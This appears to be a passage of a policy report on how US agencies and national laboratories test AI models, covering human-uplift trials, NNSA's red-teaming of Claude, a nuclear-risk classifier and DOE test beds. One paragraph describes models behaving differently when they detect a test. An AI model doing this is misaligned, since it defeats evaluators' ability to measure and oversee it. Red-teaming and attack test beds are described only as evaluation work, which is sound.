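Participants should resemble the people who will use the system. Hong and colleagues wanted beginners, so they accepted only adults with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They recruited 153 around Boston, 81% of them undergraduates. Of these, 25 dropped out or missed too many sessions. The main analysis still included them and counted them as not having finished, because leaving them out could have made the groups unequal again. Dropping out can also be part of a tool's effect, if people give up because it frustrates them.

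ARIA recruited its red team much more widely. The exercise was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). A large and varied group of volunteers is good at finding faults that a developer's staff would miss, but not at showing how often ordinary users will encounter them.

Field testing needed ordinary users more than red teaming did, but it had far fewer participants. The published scores draw on answers from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. NIST's *AI Evaluations*, an early overview of ARIA, described a plan for several thousand people to take part under test or control conditions. Nineteen people are enough to try out a questionnaire, which is a reasonable use of a pilot, but too few to show how a product affects the public.

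TOPSAIL could reach far more people. Canvas is used in over 30% of US schools, with 38% of students, according to TOPSAIL's website. Enrolment is still at an early stage. TOPSAIL's *Get involved* invites interested school leaders, developers and researchers to write to the team, and asks teachers, parents and students for ideas and concerns. At Indiana University itself, teachers can pilot Terracotta only by special request, according to *About Terracotta at IU*. Schools that volunteer for AI research may have better equipment or more enthusiastic teachers than others, so even a large sample could be unrepresentative.

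### Consent and privacy

Participants in the biology trial gave written consent after an ethics board had approved the study. They received hourly pay and could leave without losing what they had already earned. Consent is more difficult in a classroom, because students may feel unable to refuse a teacher who also marks their work. Terracotta hides students' consent decisions from the teacher, which should reduce that pressure.

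Privacy risks remain even when data is exported without names. The system must know who the students are to match their assignments with their marks, and a conversation with an AI tutor may contain family or medical details that identify the student. Access controls can reduce these risks, and the Terracotta entry on Canvas Community describes two-step authentication and accounts that expire. In March 2025 the entry still listed the policy for COPPA, the US law on children's privacy online, as "under development". TOPSAIL will need to settle this policy before it works with younger children. It will also need to decide whether an AI company may keep the children's conversations, since removing names from the exported data does not affect what the company has already received.

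Some of the people at risk may not be participants. A utility can ask its operators for consent, but it can't realistically ask every household it supplies. One solution is to run the assistant on live data but hide its recommendations from the operators. The testers can then compare its advice with what the operators did, without endangering anyone's supply. They won't learn how operators would respond to the advice, so a later stage would have to show it to a few operators under supervision.

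### When to stop

A trial needs a planned end. Without one, researchers can keep checking the results and stop when the difference happens to look convincing. If they check five times at equal intervals and stop at the first difference that would occur by chance only 5% of the time, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. They can avoid this by waiting until the end or by setting a stricter standard for each early check. Hong and colleagues decided in advance that their trial would last eight weeks, with 39 sessions.

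A test needs a separate rule for stopping because of harm. The team running the grid test might agree to halt it if an operator accepts any recommendation that would cut power to a hospital, even if the assistant is doing well on average. Someone other than the developer should decide whether to stop, and that person should see results during the trial, though the researchers should not.

Changing the rules during a trial is also risky, because researchers who have seen the results could adjust the rules to suit them. According to the Terracotta quick start guide, researchers can change an experiment, or add assignments to it, only before data collection begins. Practical work often requires more flexibility. Hong and colleagues, for example, lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial had ended because they concluded that the materials they supplied had made the original mark unrealistic.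 They made the change before they knew which participants had used language models, and they disclosed it.

### Reporting the result

In the biology trial, 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

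The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, or about 14 and 31 people. They calculated that 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting such a difference. With the low success rate they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, reliably detecting an increase from 5% to 10% would take about 470 people in each group.

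Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The estimate is useful, but the researchers turned to this analysis after the trial because success rates had been so low, and it concerns one typical task, whereas the main outcome was success in three.

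Other measures also point to a modest benefit. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but passed it when the researchers counted only people with good attendance. The researchers could have announced a success if they had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, but they had registered it publicly before the trial began, so readers can see that it showed no significant difference.

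The paper's summary states that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. This is somewhat stronger than the main result supports, since the models may still have doubled the completion rate. A better reading is that the trial found no clear effect on completing the sequence, and weak evidence that the models helped people get further.

A report should also list who funded the test and who helped with it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped fund the biology trial, and staff from several of those companies helped design it. The funders were consulted but had no authority over the design. The researchers published their analysis code. NIST published ARIA's prompts, instructions and questionnaires, which lets others repeat the tests. But developers can now train on the prompts, so a later round will need new ones. TOPSAIL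 was still in its planning phase in June 2026 and had no results.

### Another site, a newer model

The biology trial took place at one site. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, so the results do not show whether the same people could have set up a laboratory and completed a project by themselves. Experienced scientists might also have gained more from the models, because they would have been better at spotting mistakes.

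Repeating a test at several sites is the most direct way to find out how widely a result applies. Testing 100 students in each of three schools will usually reveal more about this than testing 300 in one school, provided that the report gives the result for each school. If the AI tutor helps in two schools and does nothing in the third, researchers can look for the reason. Terracotta makes repeating a test easier because several classes can run the same experiment. NIST is also producing guidance that could help sites design comparable tests. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published in August with comments due by 6 October, sets out a four-stage method. NIST also lists an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* dated 18 September.

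Test results may also fail to carry over to ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, for instance by following its safety rules more carefully than usual. Scripted prompts and tidy, invented scenarios could reveal that it is a test. Another reason to run field tests is that real users doing their own work provide fewer clues. Testers can also compare the system's behaviour in the test with logs from ordinary use, if they have permission to read them.

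Models also change during and after a trial. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight weeks of the biology trial, and participants got access to both. This kept the trial realistic, but the results describe a changing set of models. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by October the newest model in the trial was more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that current models could do. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and users may have become better at questioning them.

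Using a new model's benchmark score to adjust an old field result may be unreliable. The models in the biology trial had done very well on biology benchmarks, yet they brought beginners little measurable benefit. Much of an old trial is still useful, because the next team can reuse its tasks and scoring rules. The team will also know how often people succeed without AI, which it needs to choose a sensible number of participants.

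A standing test bed could run a continuous trial, as medical researchers sometimes do when treatments arrive one after another. Some operators would always work without the grid assistant, while others would use the current version. When a new version came out, the testers would add a group for it and compare that group with the operators working without the assistant in the same months. If the developer allowed it, they would also keep the old version running for a while to see whether the new one was safer.

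## How national laboratories test AI models

Participants in a trial with real users have to know roughly what they are taking part in, so such trials can't be used for some questions about AI. For example, a tester who wants to find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon needs to know how such weapons work, and cannot put the questions to volunteers. The Department of Energy's laboratories already have the people and buildings for this kind of secret work.

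### What the laboratories have

Three of the 17 laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain the US nuclear arsenal. They work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for the weapons and for preventing their spread. Their scientists hold security clearances and know from classified research which information would actually help someone build a nuclear weapon. AI companies can't give the physicists they hire access to that research.

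Each weapons laboratory also has data that it cannot easily share with the other two. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes how the three laboratories trained a joint language model through federated learning, exchanging only its weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned. One memorandum of understanding set the rules for handling data and transferring weights. Although this project was for training, laboratories could use a similar agreement to test one model on separate sets of secret questions and pool only the scores.

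The laboratories have very large computers, including Livermore's El Capitan, the fastest in the world. A few dozen experts questioning a chatbot need only a small part of such a machine, and its approval to hold secret data matters more to them than its speed. Speed becomes useful when testers want to run an agent thousands of times through a simulated power failure. They also need a copy of the infrastructure for this, because utilities can't deliberately break their working grids. Idaho has a full-scale test grid, and Sandia builds software copies of energy systems.

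### One test, from the model's arrival to the result

In April 2024 NNSA began red teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse it to develop nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in a top secret environment. NNSA went on to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot programme due to last until February 2025.

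Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, a cloud company. Anthropic had to bring the model to the testers because they could not send their questions to the company. An ordinary chatbot sends every question to the company's computers, and a specific question about weapon design can reveal a secret by showing which approach an expert thinks is worth asking about.

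NNSA's staff put the questions to Claude in the secure environment. Judging the answers takes the same knowledge as asking the questions. An outsider may worry about an answer that is wrong or available in any textbook, and overlook a dull-looking number that the government protects. The developer therefore has to rely on NNSA's judgement. If the testers decide an answer is dangerous, the engineers who have to fix the model may not be allowed to know why.

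Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, although it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. NNSA gave the company a list of risk indicators, based on the red teaming, that help to distinguish worrying conversations about developing weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic said NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company to use it. Anthropic's engineers could then look for dangerous conversations without seeing the secrets behind the list.

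This protects the secrets, but outsiders learn very little. They don't know how many questions the testers asked, how often Claude gave a dangerous answer, or whether the newer model was worse than the older one. The findings could improve safeguards and later models, but they could not delay Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024, months before the pilot was due to end.

### The nuclear classifier

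Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of prompts at more than 300. Anthropic ran the generated prompts through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

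The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were therefore missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of the whole set, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 0.73). A set of 300 would have contained about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

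Eighty prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if none of the 80 produces a false alarm, the true rate could be nearly 4%, at 95% confidence. Even much lower rates would matter in practice, because almost all real conversations are harmless. If 10 conversations in a million were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless ones, it would flag nine or ten of the dangerous ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would then read about a hundred false alarms for each real case.

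The test prompts also came from the same source as the classifier, so they probably resembled the prompts its builders expected. If Anthropic calculated the final scores on prompts it had already used to refine the classifier, the scores are too high. A set of prompts that NNSA wrote and held back until the end would have been a harder test.

Anthropic has since used the classifier on a share of Claude's real conversations. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it wrongly flagged some conversations about current events. A later step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, corrected these mistakes. The classifier also caught prompts from members of Anthropic's red team, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but those prompts were deliberately alarming. Anthropic did not say how many real attempts the classifier had caught, and the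 ones it missed are hard to count.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, has called the company's promise "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has none to protect. The weapons laboratories' experience gives her some support. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads their joint model project at Sandia, told Homeland Security Newswire that commercial models often do badly on NNSA's questions because the specialised data are out of reach. But a model that is useless to a weapons scientist might still help someone who knows much less, by explaining and connecting published material. NNSA's red-team findings could largely settle the argument, but they are secret. For now, the classifier is a reasonable precaution against a danger that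 outsiders cannot measure.

### The order to test, and its end

NNSA had been testing Claude for six months before the government made such tests a formal task. In October, a national security memorandum from the White House (2024) directed DOE to seek, within 120 days, the capability to test rapidly and systematically whether AI models create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. DOE was to act mainly through NNSA, working closely with the safety institute at NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA). It was also to build and maintain the infrastructure for these tests, which would have turned a pilot with one company into a standing test bed.

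In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that rescinded the 2024 one, according to FedScoop's *Trump issues a new AI national security memo*. The 2024 instruction therefore no longer binds NNSA. The Department of Energy's *AI*, an undated overview of the department's national security work, says that NNSA leads nuclear and radiological testing for the whole government and that DOE coordinates assessments of chemical, biological and other threats. This coordination overlaps with the work of TRAINS, the taskforce through which several agencies test models together.

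NNSA can test a model without a presidential order, as it did in April 2024, but it needs a developer willing to supply the model. Breaking Defense reported that the new memorandum urges closer collaboration with AI companies that meet the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic, the company in NNSA's best-known test, is the exception and is in dispute with the administration. The memorandum does allow a waiver for Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which the NSA uses.

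### Los Alamos and OpenAI

Biological risk is harder to judge from a model's answers alone, because a beginner with perfect instructions may still fail at the lab work. In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study of this problem, to be led by the laboratory's new AI Risks Technical Assessment Group. They planned to give GPT-4o, a model that could handle images and speech, to people doing a safe laboratory task. Los Alamos said that it would assess experts and that nobody had tested such a model in a laboratory before.

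The published study used beginners and a different model. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that early volunteers found the video and voice version distracting and relied on its text instead. It also kept giving instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to ChatGPT o1, which seemed to solve these problems, though people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

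Ten laboratory employees with no experience of this kind of work took part. The researchers randomly assigned five to use o1 and the internet, and five to use only the internet. Each participant had to make common laboratory bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a standard exercise that takes about three days. Participants could try twice, and the researchers then checked for the precursor with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules.

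| Outcome | Internet only | ChatGPT o1 and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Finished, and the instrument confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The o1 users' large lead on the first attempt could be due to chance. If o1 had made no difference, they would still have led by at least that much about one time in four. The groups differed by one person on the other two measures. Experts helped participants in both groups who got stuck, so the results don't show how people would manage alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged that the study was too small for statistical conclusions and called the results "consistent with" AI raising people's skills. Los Alamos National Laboratory had been less careful five months earlier, when its *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological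 research* (2025) presented the findings as showing ways that AI can improve a novice's skills. The Los Alamos figures are equally consistent with the result of the much larger trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no clear effect on its main outcome.

The study is more useful for its advice on task design. A good task should be safe even when a participant gets it wrong, and hard enough that few people succeed without AI. It should resemble what a malicious person would need to do. Testers should be able to score it objectively and split it into segments, so that someone who fails one segment can start the next with fresh material. The laboratory's own task was too easy by these standards, since three of the five people without AI finished it.

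Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should focus on observing how people use AI, and that formal statistical tests make little sense when participants vary so much. Observation did reveal the imaginary red button, which no benchmark score would have shown. It also suggested that, as a safeguard, models could refuse to explain how to operate particular laboratory equipment. But a government deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know how much the model helps, which it can't learn from watching ten people.

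A laboratory study takes weeks to months, which is too long to repeat for each new model. For future work, they suggest one or a few large studies, possibly run by a consortium, to find the exact points where AI helps. Researchers would turn those points into a benchmark of text, audio and video that they could run on every new release. A shared test bed would suit this well if its staff occasionally repeated the human study to check that the benchmark still predicted what people could do.

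### Test beds for the energy sector

DOE's work on energy is less secret, and companies can bring their own systems. Much of it belongs to AI-FORTS (Artificial Intelligence for Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems), a programme of the department's energy cybersecurity office, CESER. DOE's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* lists the programme's aims as defending energy infrastructure against attackers who use AI, using AI for defence, and protecting the AI systems that energy companies run. ExecutiveGov dates the programme to 2024.

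In April 2026 CESER and Lawrence Livermore launched Mjölnir, a test bed for AI models used in energy operations, planning and grid management. Users upload a model and choose attacks designed to manipulate it or extract private information from it. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the results indicate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something else has failed or an attacker has got in. The test bed is open to utilities, grid operators, vendors, AI companies, laboratories, research institutions and "other qualified organizations".

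Suppose a utility is choosing between two models that forecast demand for electricity. Mjölnir could make the same small changes to the weather data that each model receives and measure how far each forecast moves. The utility would learn which model is more robust and by how much, but only against the attacks that Livermore has included. The test bed therefore needs new attacks as criminals and researchers invent them. The announcement contained no results and no list of attacks.

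Uploading works well for a forecasting model that the utility owns, but less well for a grid assistant built on a commercial language model, because the developer usually keeps the weights and the utility only sends questions over the internet. An assistant's behaviour also depends on much more than its model. CESER and Livermore addressed this second problem in July 2026 with Stormbreaker, an extension of Mjölnir for language models and agents.

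The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) names six things that affect a result: the model, its standing instructions, the user's prompts, guidance on particular skills, the available tools, and the environment. Ordinary benchmarks change only the model. In Stormbreaker's "configuration transfer", testers change one or more of the other five and measure the effect. For example, they could give the grid assistant the same storm twice, once with a tool that calculates the load on each line and once without.

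With three versions of each of the six parts, there are 729 possible systems. Testers who start from one standard system and change a single part at a time need to test only 13, but they will miss problems that appear only in combination, such as a new tool that is dangerous only under the new instructions. A sensible compromise is to test the 13 and then add the combinations that customers are most likely to use.

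Stormbreaker's other method, "limit discovery", makes a scenario harder until the model fails. The assistant might first deal with one broken line, then two, then five with a false alarm among them. An operator learns more from this than from a pass mark, since two assistants that both pass an easy test may fail at very different points. Testers should repeat each level several times, because a language model can fail one run by chance and pass the next. They can also use Stormbreaker to study how well AI would help an attacker, so DOE has reason to be careful about who uses it.

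Sandia National Laboratories is working on its own test bed, STAISYS (Scaled Testing for AI Systems), one of four AI-FORTS projects it leads. Sandia's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes a plan to put AI into emulated energy systems and attack it there. In an emulation, copies of real control software run on ordinary computers, so an attacker's commands have much the same effects as on real equipment. The team will also model the steps an attacker could take to get from first entry to serious damage.

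The most promising part of the plan is its use of statistics. One simulated attack that causes a blackout shows that a blackout is possible, but a utility also wants to know how likely it is. If testers ran 1,000 attacks with small random differences and 50 caused a blackout, they could estimate the rate at 5%, plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points. That margin accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the emulated grid, which Sandia would have to check against physical equipment such as Idaho's. As of August 2026, Sandia had announced goals for STAISYS but no results.

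The other three Sandia projects develop AI tools that detect, explain or respond to attacks. One will build on C2E2, an earlier tool that finds threats to energy networks with 95% accuracy, according to DOE figures reported by ExecutiveGov. STAISYS would be an obvious place to test such tools, but Sandia would then be testing its own products. Livermore could provide a more independent check.

### The Genesis Mission

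The government's plans for AI at the laboratories are much larger than any of these test beds. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, DOE is to connect supercomputers, AI systems and scientific instruments in a single platform, using the expertise of roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. The platform includes the laboratories' existing supercomputers and secure cloud computing, according to the passage of the executive order quoted by Lockwood.

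Some of the work in DOE's Genesis Mission contributes to AI testing. DOE presents Mjölnir as part of the mission, and has offered $293 million in competitive funding for 26 scientific and technical challenges, including the cybersecurity of AI tools. American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) describes another challenge, in which AI agents would draft safety analyses for nuclear facilities and run large simulations. This would require "verification and testing harnesses for AI outputs" and complete logs of what the agents did. Other laboratories could reuse a harness that reliably caught mistakes in a nuclear safety analysis.

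Most of the work, however, is scientific. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects, on subjects including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*). DOE and its laboratories lead a total of 87, and a first round of funding gave 342 organisations access to a shared science platform, according to GovCIO Media & Research. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary in charge of the Genesis Mission, has said that the laboratories don't have enough computing capacity for it. AIP, a publisher of science policy news, quoted him as calling the gap between what researchers could use and what exists "massive".

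Testers will have to compete for that capacity, and probably even more for people. A red-team exercise on nuclear risk needs little machine time, but it does need cleared scientists who understand both weapons and language models, and who could also be useful to a fusion project. Budgets add to the pressure. AIP reported that Democratic congresswoman Deborah Ross welcomed the mission but complained that the administration had dismissed "world-class scientists" and proposed a 7% cut to DOE's Office of Science for 2026. This evidence suggests that Genesis provides better tools for testing but makes it harder to find staff to use them. DOE could reduce the problem by reserving a fixed number of staff hours and a share of computer time for tests.

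### When the tester is also a customer

The mission also brings the laboratories closer to the companies whose models they test. In December 2025 DOE signed agreements on Genesis with 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the chip maker NVIDIA, according to ExecutiveGov's *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*. Earlier, in January 2025, Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI would give about 15,000 laboratory scientists access to its models. OpenAI would also work with Microsoft to install o1 or a similar model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Los Alamos was studying the biological risks of OpenAI's models at the time.

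Livermore, the home of Mjölnir, began piloting xAI's chatbot Grok at the end of June 2025 to answer general questions, summarise information and write documents. FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI’s Grok* found that DOE's inventory of AI uses still listed the pre-deployment testing and the impact assessment as in progress. A pilot can be part of such testing, but a bad result is more inconvenient to act on once staff rely on the tool.

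These relationships can affect a test even if nobody falsifies anything. A laboratory that hopes for early access to the next model might ask easier questions, take longer to publish a bad result or decide not to repeat a test. But partnership also helps testers. OpenAI provided models and technical help for the Los Alamos study, and NNSA could not have tested Claude in a secret environment without Anthropic's cooperation.

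As precautions, Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research fund, had a review board for human subjects approve the plan, and used an instrument for the final measurement. Romero-Severson and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI had provided access to its models, and declared no other conflicts. Their declaration covers the researchers but not the laboratory's wider dealings with OpenAI, which a reader would also want to know about.

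The laboratories' legal status is another possible safeguard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research and development centres, which work under long-term government contracts, act as independent assessors of advanced models. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. The proposal responds to an executive order under which the NSA both sets the standard for dangerous cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. It names centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as candidates and would leave the final decision with government agencies.

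Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have the same status, so in principle they already have this protection. It guards against a developer paying for a favourable result, but does much less about other ties, such as free access to models, a joint supercomputer project or software that thousands of employees use every day. Laboratories could publish a list of these ties with each test result, and separate the staff who manage partnerships from those who run tests. For secret tests, which outsiders cannot check, a second cleared laboratory that doesn't use the product could repeat a sample of the questions.

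France's national measurement and testing laboratory, the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), has a different conflict of interest. It belongs to INESIA, the French AI safety institute founded in 2025, along with the national cybersecurity agency and other public bodies. Since 2021 it has also certified companies' processes for developing AI. Companies pay for certification, which gives LNE a reason to keep them happy. But its certification rules are public, so a rejected company or a competitor can check a decision against them. NNSA cannot allow the same check when it tests AI models on nuclear topics, because publishing the questions would reveal the information the test is meant to protect.

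## How US agencies divide the work and obtain models

NNSA had been testing Claude for four months before DOE and the Department of Commerce agreed which of them would ask AI companies for their models. Without such an agreement, a nuclear agency, a measurement agency and several laboratories might each ask a developer for the same new model and set their own terms. The developer could then favour the tester it expected to be least demanding.

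The two departments reached their agreement in August 2024, and its full text is public. Since then, a wider taskforce and a new executive order have brought in the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, which publish much less about how they test.

### The memorandum between Energy and Commerce

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* took effect on 22 August 2024, when the director of NIST signed it for the Department of Commerce. It covers evaluations of open and proprietary AI models, research on reducing their risks, and work on shared test beds.

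DOE leads all evaluations of nuclear and radiological threats, classified or not. Commerce leads unclassified evaluations of other threats, including cyberattacks, models that act without supervision and loss of human control. Commerce also leads unclassified evaluations of chemical and biological threats, while DOE runs its own classified and unclassified tests. If a new model seemed to give good advice on making a toxin, NIST could compare its answers with published papers, and a DOE laboratory could compare them with classified research.

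Commerce also puts DOE in touch with foreign governments and outside evaluators. It leads negotiations with AI companies on behalf of both departments, so a developer has one main counterpart. But DOE plans to share classified results only with Commerce staff who hold a clearance and need to know them, so a Commerce official could end up asking a company for more time with a model without knowing what had worried the laboratory's staff.

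DOE and Commerce exchange no money under the agreement. Each department pays its own costs and supervises its own staff, and neither promises to lend any. DOE will tell Commerce which computers are available, including classified cloud systems, and will make its "best effort within existing processes" to grant requests to use them. Contractors run most of the laboratories, so their staff take part when DOE directs them to under the operating contracts. An agreement without money is easy to sign because neither department has to ask Congress for anything, but it is harder to carry out when a laboratory manager must choose between a funded fusion project and an unfunded request from Commerce.

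The departments intend to share their plans, their requirements for using test beds and their evaluations of models. They will mark sensitive material before sending it. Before the departments share a company's trade secrets, officials and lawyers on both sides may have to negotiate a further agreement. A laboratory should therefore start the paperwork well before it expects to receive a model.

The memorandum has no procedure for settling disputes. Each department appoints a principal coordinator, and the two coordinators plan to meet at least once a year. If they disagree, neither can compel the other, because the memorandum creates no legal obligations, and either department can leave with 30 days' notice. If both departments wanted the same unreleased model in the last week before its launch, someone more senior would have to choose between them, and the model might launch before that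 decision was made. Partners writing a similar agreement could name the decision-maker in advance and set a default, such as running the classified test first because it is harder to reschedule.

### Whether the memorandum is still in force

The memorandum's background section cites President Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110, which required NIST to work with DOE on making test beds available. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for members of Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

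The memorandum did not lapse with the order, because its legal authority comes from Acts of Congress, which a president cannot repeal by executive order. DOE signed under section 646 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, and Commerce signed under the laws that set out NIST's functions. The memorandum's five-year term runs until 22 August 2029 unless the departments end it early.

One of the departments may have withdrawn from the memorandum, since the text does not require a department to announce its withdrawal publicly. The memorandum probably remains in force under its own terms, but a laboratory planning to rely on it should ask for written confirmation and the names of the current coordinators. The original coordinator for Commerce was the director of the US AI Safety Institute, which has since changed its name twice.

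DOE still describes NNSA as the government's lead for nuclear and radiological testing, so at least that part of the division of work has lasted. The joint work on chemical and biological risks is harder to follow. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release on the agreement, *Commerce Department and DOE Sign Memorandum of Understanding*, listed classified evaluations of these risks as a key focus, so outsiders would not expect to see many results.

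### The TRAINS taskforce

An agreement between two departments leaves out the government's hackers, its medical researchers and the armed forces. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up TRAINS to bring them in. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

- the institute itself, as chair;
- the Department of Defense, including its AI office and the NSA;
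- ten national laboratories, along with DOE itself;
- CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), which helps protect civilian networks, and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security;
- the National Institutes of Health.

Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members contribute experts and equipment, develop evaluation methods and benchmarks together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

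NIST did not set out how the taskforce tests a model, but its membership and the 2024 memorandum suggest a likely sequence. Suppose a developer offers a new language model that utilities might later use in a grid assistant. The chair would agree on the terms of access with the developer. NNSA and the weapons laboratories would handle the nuclear questions, the NSA and CISA would test how well the model can hack, and other laboratories could assess the risk to power systems. Each group would work where it could protect its own secrets. The chair would then have to combine the findings for the developer, even though some members might not be allowed to read all of them.

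PNNL sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads its investment in generative AI, to the taskforce (PNNL, 2024). A psychologist is a sensible choice because the harm a model can do depends partly on how people use its answers. Baweja described the taskforce as a chance to evaluate models before companies deploy them. Hodas expected the tests to help show which safeguards the models need.

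By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, though NIST did not name the new ones. A month later, President Trump rescinded the 2024 national security memorandum, which NIST had cited as the taskforce's mandate. The taskforce could continue without it as long as agencies keep sending people, but it could also end without an announcement. NIST still lists joint work with several of these departments among CAISI's tasks, so at least some of the cooperation has probably survived.

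### How models reach the testers

Developers supply their models under voluntary agreements. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover every company with a frontier model.

The agreements of May 2026 with Google, Microsoft and xAI narrowed the second gap but not the first. According to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, a Romanian press report, US officials would not say which models they had tested or what terms they had negotiated. They said the work covers cyberattacks, biological security and chemical weapons, and includes joint research and advice on good practice. OpenAI confirmed that it had supplied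 GPT-5.5 for national security testing before its release.

At that point the centre had completed about 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The centre can therefore obtain models, but the total doesn't measure how thoroughly it tests them, since 40 evaluations could mean 40 models tested once or four models tested on ten subjects each. It would be more useful to know which models were tested, how many days the testers had with each one, and how often the developer changed something as a result.

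If agencies get access to a model before release, the developer has time to fix any problems they find. Access after release also matters, because companies change models and their safeguards while people are using them. If a company updates the model inside the grid assistant in June, results from an April test are for a version that is no longer sold.

An agreement should also settle which version of the model the testers receive. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who asks it how to attack a substation may learn only that it refuses. A version with reduced safeguards better shows what the model could do for a criminal who got past the refusals or stole the weights, but it is a poor guide to what ordinary customers will experience. Testers need both versions and should report the results separately. The version with reduced safeguards also needs stricter security,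 because a leak would give outsiders a more dangerous model than the public one.

Commerce negotiates these agreements for itself and DOE, so national laboratories can benefit from them. University test beds and utilities with their own test grids are not part of the memorandum and have to approach developers themselves. CAISI could help by publishing a standard agreement that smaller sites could copy, including confidentiality terms and a list of what testers may publish.

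### What Executive Order 14409 requires

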